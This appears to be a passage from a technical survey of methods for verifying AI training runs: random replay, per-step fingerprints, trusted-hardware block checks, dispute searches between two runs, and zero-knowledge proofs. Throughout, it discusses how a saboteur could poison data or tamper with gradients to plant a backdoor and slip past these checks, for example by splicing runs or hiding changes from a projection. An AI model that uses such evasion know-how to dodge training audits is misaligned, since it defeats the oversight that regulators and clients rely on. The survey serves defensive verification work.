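But 6,300 checks are only 1.2% of the run. If faults are scattered over m updates, the verifier has to replay about 3/m of the run, regardless of its length or batch size. With batches of 4 million tokens, for example, the largest model's run would have 65,000 updates, and 780 checks, again 1.2%, would be enough. Random checking is therefore practical against 250 scattered faults, but the verifier would have to replay about 26% of the run if there were ten faults, and 95% if there were only one.

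Nobody has established how few updates a saboteur needs to tamper with. Souly and colleagues found that when they packed more poisoned documents into each batch, the attack needed more of them in total. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. Both findings suggest that a single update of ordinary size may often be too little, but the researchers did not look for the minimum and tested only simple behaviours. A saboteur who changes gradients directly doesn't need poisoned documents. In one experiment by Su and colleagues, an attacker changed each of ten chosen predictions by manipulating 100 of 10,000 steps, and the accuracy of the image classifier fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

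One document makes up only about 0.34% of a batch of 491,520 tokens, so replay exposes a poisoned update only if the tolerance is very tight. If the prover lists the poisoned documents openly, all the updates are valid and replay will find no fault, so the verifier has to inspect the data. Xia and colleagues exclude this case from the scope of their audit.

Random checks suit a client or regulator who wants to know whether the declared amount of training took place. Someone who saves 1% of the computation by skipping steps has to skip about 1% of them, so 299 single-step checks are enough for a run of any length. However, random checks will almost certainly miss a splice, which a screen for unusually large updates can find.

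Random checks and screening offer less assurance against a hidden behaviour, since a few ordinary-looking updates may escape both. Jin and colleagues suggest that a client concerned about poisoned data check only the block that handles the input, at every training step. That would cover the whole run for one kind of fault but would not detect tampering in the other blocks. Ruling out such faults in general requires a check on every update, which proposals such as *Training Witnesses* aim to provide with less computation than a full replay.

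## Schemes that cover every update instead of choosing some

A verifier who has to rule out even one invalid update needs evidence about all of them. Instead of replaying the whole run, the verifier can apply a quick test at every step, compare the run with a second training run, or check a cryptographic proof of the whole computation. A second run or a complete proof can expose a single invalid update anywhere in the run, but existing quick tests can't, because they check that the updates are consistent with one another and don't check that each one is correct.

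### Fingerprints at every step

In *Training Witnesses*, a small monitoring program runs beside the training code on the trainer's machine. Before each update, it records fingerprints of the weights, the optimiser state and the batch. Afterwards, it records fingerprints of the new weights and optimiser state. These records, and a random number that the program generated itself for this run, determine whether it replays the update. In the main tests, each update had a 1% chance of being replayed. The program makes this choice right after the update, while the old state is still available, so the trainer doesn't have to store checkpoints for a later audit.

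The verifier receives the signed chain of records and checks that each update starts from the fingerprints the previous one ended with, that every replay passed, and that the delivered model matches a fingerprint in the chain.

Hashing all the weights at every step would slow training down, so the program first condenses them. It multiplies each weight matrix, whose rows have n entries, by a fixed random matrix Q with n rows and l columns, and hashes the much smaller result. If someone changes a row by δ, the result stays the same only if δQ = 0. Any l rows of a random Q are almost certainly linearly independent, so a change must alter at least l + 1 entries of the row to go undetected.

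Suppose a row has three weights and Q has one column, (1, 2, 2)/3. The condensed value is (w₁ + 2w₂ + 2w₃)/3, which shifts if any single weight changes. It stays the same if w₁ rises by 2 and w₂ falls by 1, so a change can stay hidden, but only if it alters at least two weights.

The fingerprints expose a trainer who swaps the weights between two steps, but not a step computed incorrectly, because the program fingerprints the wrong result and the next update starts from it. Only a replay can reveal that error. During the replay, the program compares the condensed weights, the whole optimiser state and one randomly chosen weight with the values from the original step.

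The soundness theorem limits the chance that a log with at least k invalid updates passes. Let p be the share of updates that the program replays, N the number of weights, and g the smallest number of weights that a hidden change can alter. Apart from the negligible chance of breaking the cryptography, the limit is

(1 − pg/N)^k.

The theorem's guarantee is much weaker than it looks. For a model with 2 billion weights, g = 21 and p = 0.01, the fraction pg/N is about 10⁻¹⁰, so even a log with a million invalid updates could pass 99.99% of the time. The guarantee is this weak because the theorem must cover a trainer who hides every change from the projection and leaves the optimiser state correct, so that only the comparison of one random weight can find the fault.

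Most faults are easier to detect. If the trainer uses the wrong batch, for instance, the optimiser state comes out differently, and replaying that update exposes it. If each update is replayed with probability p, the chance that k invalid updates all escape is (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.01, this is 99% for one invalid update, 90% for ten and 8% for 250. The tests agreed with these estimates. The researchers inserted, removed or replaced training text, and detected the tampering almost every time at the amounts known to poison a model. But they spread the changes evenly over the run, which makes them easier to catch by random replay.

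They also tried to change a 100-million-weight model in ways that the projection should miss, but the projection detected every attempt. These changes would be invisible in exact arithmetic, so the projection probably detected them because of rounding errors, which a more careful attacker might avoid.

The scheme is practical for the trainer. It made training a model with 2.02 billion weights take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. But the verifier has to trust a program that runs on a machine the trainer controls. The program hides its secret keys in obfuscated code, and the security argument assumes that the trainer can't extract them or alter the program. An AI agent failed to forge a record in the eight hours the researchers gave it, but they did not commission a professional security audit.

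*Training Witnesses* therefore removes one kind of fault without replay and reduces the computation that random replay needs for the rest, but it doesn't make a small subset representative. A forger who splices two runs between recorded updates will fail the chain check. If the forger instead records the jump as an update, the program has a 1% chance of replaying it.

### Replaying part of a model

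Jin and colleagues reduce the size of each check instead. Their system, AFTUNE, is for clients who pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a model whose weights they aren't allowed to see. The checks run inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the machine's owner can't read or alter. These environments have too little memory for a large language model, so AFTUNE divides the computation into blocks that each cover a few layers and a few training steps.

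The provider records only what crosses the edges of a block: the values and gradients that pass to and from neighbouring layers, and the weights and optimiser state at the first and last step. The checker can recompute everything inside the block from these records. Dividing a 1,000-step run of a 32-layer model into blocks of 4 layers by 8 steps gives 8 × 125 = 1,000 blocks. Replaying one block takes about as much computation as a single full training step.

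For Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion weights, recording the evidence made training take 11% to 28% longer, depending on the block size. With the largest blocks, one check took about two minutes. The evidence took up 179 gigabytes for every 2,048 training samples, or about 8.7 terabytes for a job with 100,000 samples. Running all training inside the protected environment would make sampling unnecessary, but even for a much smaller image model this took 31 times as long as ordinary training.

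AFTUNE provides evidence about every update, but the client checks only a random sample of it. If the provider tampers with one block, a client that checks 1% of the blocks has a 1% chance of finding it, whatever the block size. Smaller blocks help detect tampering that extends over many layers or steps, because it then affects more blocks.

### Finding the first disagreement between two runs

If someone else has repeated the training, the verifier can find the decisive update by comparing the two runs. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) adapts this method from blockchains. A client who suspects a fault asks an auditor to repeat the training. The trainer and the auditor each save a hash of every checkpoint and arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree, where each node is the hash of the two nodes below it, so the root depends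 on every checkpoint.

If the two roots match, so do all the checkpoints. If they differ, the parties compare the nodes for the first half of the run. They continue in that half if those nodes differ and in the second half if they match. Each comparison halves the stretch that can contain the first disagreement. A run with 78,000 checkpoints needs 17 comparisons, because 78,000 is between 2¹⁶ (65,536) and 2¹⁷ (131,072).

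The search ends at the first checkpoint where the parties disagree. They agree on the one before it, so a judge can load that state, replay one update and see who is right. Both parties committed to their roots beforehand, so neither can change its account during the search.

The decisive update may be small, uninfluential and anywhere in the run. Nothing about the update itself distinguishes it, so a verifier who has only the log can't pick it in advance. Comparing the log with the second run shows which update it is. If the runs agree throughout and one party was honest, the judge doesn't have to replay anything.

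This greatly reduces the judge's work but not the total work, because the auditor has to compute all 78,000 steps before the search can begin. The method also fails if both parties cheat in the same way, because they then have nothing to dispute.

### Making different machines agree

The search requires honest runs to match bit for bit. Otherwise it would stop at the first rounding difference and count it as one party's error. Deterministic software is enough for an exact match if both parties use the same type of GPU, but an auditor often has different hardware.

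Srivastava and colleagues eliminated the small differences between the trainer's and auditor's results. Both parties calculate with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer. Rounding removes most differences, but two nearly equal results can still fall on either side of a rounding boundary. If the parties rounded to whole numbers, for example, 2.4999 would become 2 and 2.5001 would become 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way when its own result is close to the boundary.

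With this method, three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical weights for ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and GPT-2, with 117 million. The trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times. The auditor needed only 20 to 25 corrections per step, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so the trainer had to log far more. At about 96 megabytes per step, the rounding log for the 100 epochs of ResNet-50 training would take up about 7.5 terabytes. A trainer could also choose the rounding direction in borderline cases to its own advantage. The researchers think this gives too little freedom to plant a chosen backdoor, but they leave a full analysis to later work.

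In *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a client gives the same job to at least two providers and acts as referee if their results differ. Every machine adds numbers in the same order, which avoids the need for rounding logs. This made training a Llama model with a billion weights take 67% longer on an A100 GPU and 374% longer on an older T4.

Hashing the full state of a model with 8 billion weights takes about 15 seconds, so the providers don't do it at every step. They might hash 20 checkpoints, find the stretch where their results diverge, and rerun only that stretch, hashing 20 checkpoints spaced closer together. In a run of 78,000 steps, four rounds are enough to find the step where they diverge. Each provider recomputes about 1/20 + 1/400 + … = 5.3% of the run. The referee then narrows the dispute to one operation within that step, such as a matrix multiplication, which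 takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The referee accepts the right result if at least one provider was honest, but accepts a wrong one if they all cheated.

*Verde* covered runs on a single GPU. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) extended exact agreement to a model with 1.61 billion weights that they trained on a cluster. Anyone can replay a step of that run on one NVIDIA GPU, a CPU or an Apple chip and should get the same bits. The plan is for many volunteers to check individual steps until they have covered the whole run.

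This is a full replay split among many people, so it needs no second trainer and no rule for selecting updates, but it does need coordination. If volunteers picked steps at random, covering a run of 78,000 steps would take about 924,000 replays on average, because they would repeat many steps before reaching the last few. Assigning the steps would reduce this to 78,000 replays, provided that every volunteer reported honestly.

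*TAO* (2025) proposes a search that doesn't require exact agreement. The parties narrow their dispute to one operation, using a separate tolerance for each type of operation. They then compare the result with a theoretical limit on rounding error or, if that limit is too loose, let a committee vote. A tolerance is easier to justify for one operation than for a whole training step, because one operation is simple enough that its maximum rounding error can be calculated.

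### One proof for the whole run

A zero-knowledge proof of training shows that a model came from a declared algorithm and a committed dataset without revealing the model or the data. It needs no second run and no honest auditor. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that such proofs are much harder for training than for running a finished model because training takes far more computation, carries its state from step to step and often involves randomness.

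With recursive proofs, one short proof can cover all the steps. The first proof shows that step 1 leads from the committed starting weights to W₁. The next shows that step 2 leads from W₁ to W₂ and also that the first proof is valid. This is possible because checking a proof is itself a computation, which another proof can cover. After T steps, the verifier checks only the last proof. If any earlier step was wrong, the prover can't produce a valid last proof without breaking the cryptography. Replaying only the last update doesn't verify the earlier ones, because a step computed correctly from wrong weights still passes.

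Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) built such a system, called Kaizen, in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*. They tested it on VGG-11, an image classifier, with 10 million weights and batches of 16 images. The final proof is 1.36 megabytes, and a verifier can check it in 103 milliseconds, however long the run was. Producing it took 22 minutes per training step, so a run of 78,000 steps would take 3.3 years to prove. Later papers cite about 15 minutes per step, which would mean 2.2 years. Srivastava and colleagues' method took 6 seconds per step to train and audit a VGG-11 network.

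Another system, zkDL, is much faster. *Training Witnesses* reports that it takes less than a second per update for a model with 10 million weights, so proving 78,000 updates would take less than 22 hours. But zkDL proves each update separately and doesn't fold them into one certificate.

Most of these systems also prove a slightly different computation from the one the GPU performed. They work with whole numbers modulo a large prime, so the prover must convert the weights and gradients to fixed-point numbers. Training amplifies small differences, so the converted run may end at different weights from the GPU's.

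### A proposal for the largest models

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes a way to avoid both the conversion and most of the proving. The developer first commits to the training procedure, the data and the starting weights. During training, it publishes hashes of several intermediate results in every layer. Devices on the cables between machines record hashes of the network traffic, so the developer can't easily report a computation that never took place.

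The auditor then chooses steps to examine. The developer reruns those steps on its own GPUs and proves that the results match the earlier hashes and follow the rules of ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Further proofs can combine these into a certificate of about 200 kilobytes.

For a model with 405 billion weights, the paper estimates that all this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, mostly because of deterministic arithmetic. Nobody has measured this at that scale. The estimate assumes about three years of development and covers only the initial training of dense models, which use all their weights for each word. It excludes reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each word.

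A certificate of this kind covers only the steps the auditor chose. The paper refers to the PCP theorem, a result in complexity theory which implies that anyone can rewrite a proof so that a few random checks will probably expose any error. The rewriting spreads the effect of an error over much of the text. The proposal publishes hashes of training results without such rewriting, so a single invalid step stays in one place and random selection will probably miss it.

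The auditor also samples within each chosen step. To check a large matrix product, the auditor selects 4,605 entries at random. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is about 10⁻²⁰, but if only one in a million is wrong, the chance of finding any is 0.46%.

Freivalds' algorithm is a much better test for exact numbers. To check whether AB = C, the verifier picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. For 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, this takes about 3 million multiplications instead of a billion, and repeating it with new vectors makes even one wrong entry very unlikely to go undetected. In floating-point arithmetic, rounding makes the two sides differ even when C is correct. Finding an equally efficient test for rounded products is one of the paper's thirteen open problems, and solving it would make checking every update much more practical.

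Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider three other problems critical: giving developers a faster deterministic version of attention, giving auditors a way to match network traffic to the intermediate results it carries, and producing a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a network with at least a million weights. The paper says the last has never been demonstrated. This claim is hard to reconcile with Kaizen's proof for a network with 10 million weights, unless it refers only to proofs about ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

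### Proofs about the finished model

For some models, a prover can skip the training steps and prove only that the final weights are close to the best possible ones. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this for convex problems, where every local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum. If the curvature of the loss is at least μ in every direction, the weights are at most ‖∇L‖/μ from the minimum. With a gradient of length 0.01 and μ = 0.1, that distance is at most 0.1.

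If a proof compares the final weights with the best possible set, the size of the statement to prove doesn't depend on the number of training steps. The comparison also prevents a trainer from trying many random seeds and keeping a valid but biased run, which a proof of every step would accept. However, the training loss of a deep network is not convex, and honest runs end at very different weights, so the verifier has no single best set to use as a reference.

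*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lets a trainer prove how well a finished language model performs. The trainer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves the model's loss on them. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. This may be enough for a customer, but a regulator learns nothing from the proof about the data or computation used to train the model, because a stolen model would pass as easily as an honestly trained one.

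### Costs, trust and scale

The table compares the schemes that deal with the training run itself.

| Scheme | Extra work for the prover | Work for the verifier | What the verifier must trust | Largest model tested (weights) | Chance of exposing one invalid update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Training Witnesses* | Up to 19% more time | Checking a record that grows with the run | The program on the trainer's machine | 2.02 billion | About 1% if 1% are replayed |
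| Jin and colleagues | 11–28% more time for the largest model | Half a minute to two minutes per block | The protected hardware | 14 billion | The share of blocks checked |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 20–40% more time | A full second run by the auditor, one step for the judge | At least one honest auditor | 117 million | Certain |
| Arun and colleagues | A second provider and slower arithmetic | One operation if there is a dispute | At least one honest provider | 8 billion (fine-tuning) | Certain |
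| Donaghy and colleagues | Slower arithmetic | A full replay, shared among many | An honest check of every step | 1.61 billion | Certain |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | 22 minutes per step | 103 milliseconds | The cryptography | 10 million | Practically certain |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | 2–10% (estimated) | Choosing steps and checking a short proof | The cryptography and the network devices | None | The share of steps chosen |

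For models with more than a billion weights, every tested scheme that is certain to expose a single fault relies on repeating the whole run. A client who fine-tunes a small model can pay two providers to do the same job. A regulator can hardly demand this for a frontier model, where one run could cost $100 million, the budget Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume.

However, the second run can wait until someone has reason to suspect a fault. If the developer trained reproducibly and committed to its checkpoints at the time, an auditor could repeat the training years later and find the first invalid update, as long as the data and software still existed. The possibility of an audit might deter a developer even if audits were rare, but it would not protect anyone who used the model before the audit.
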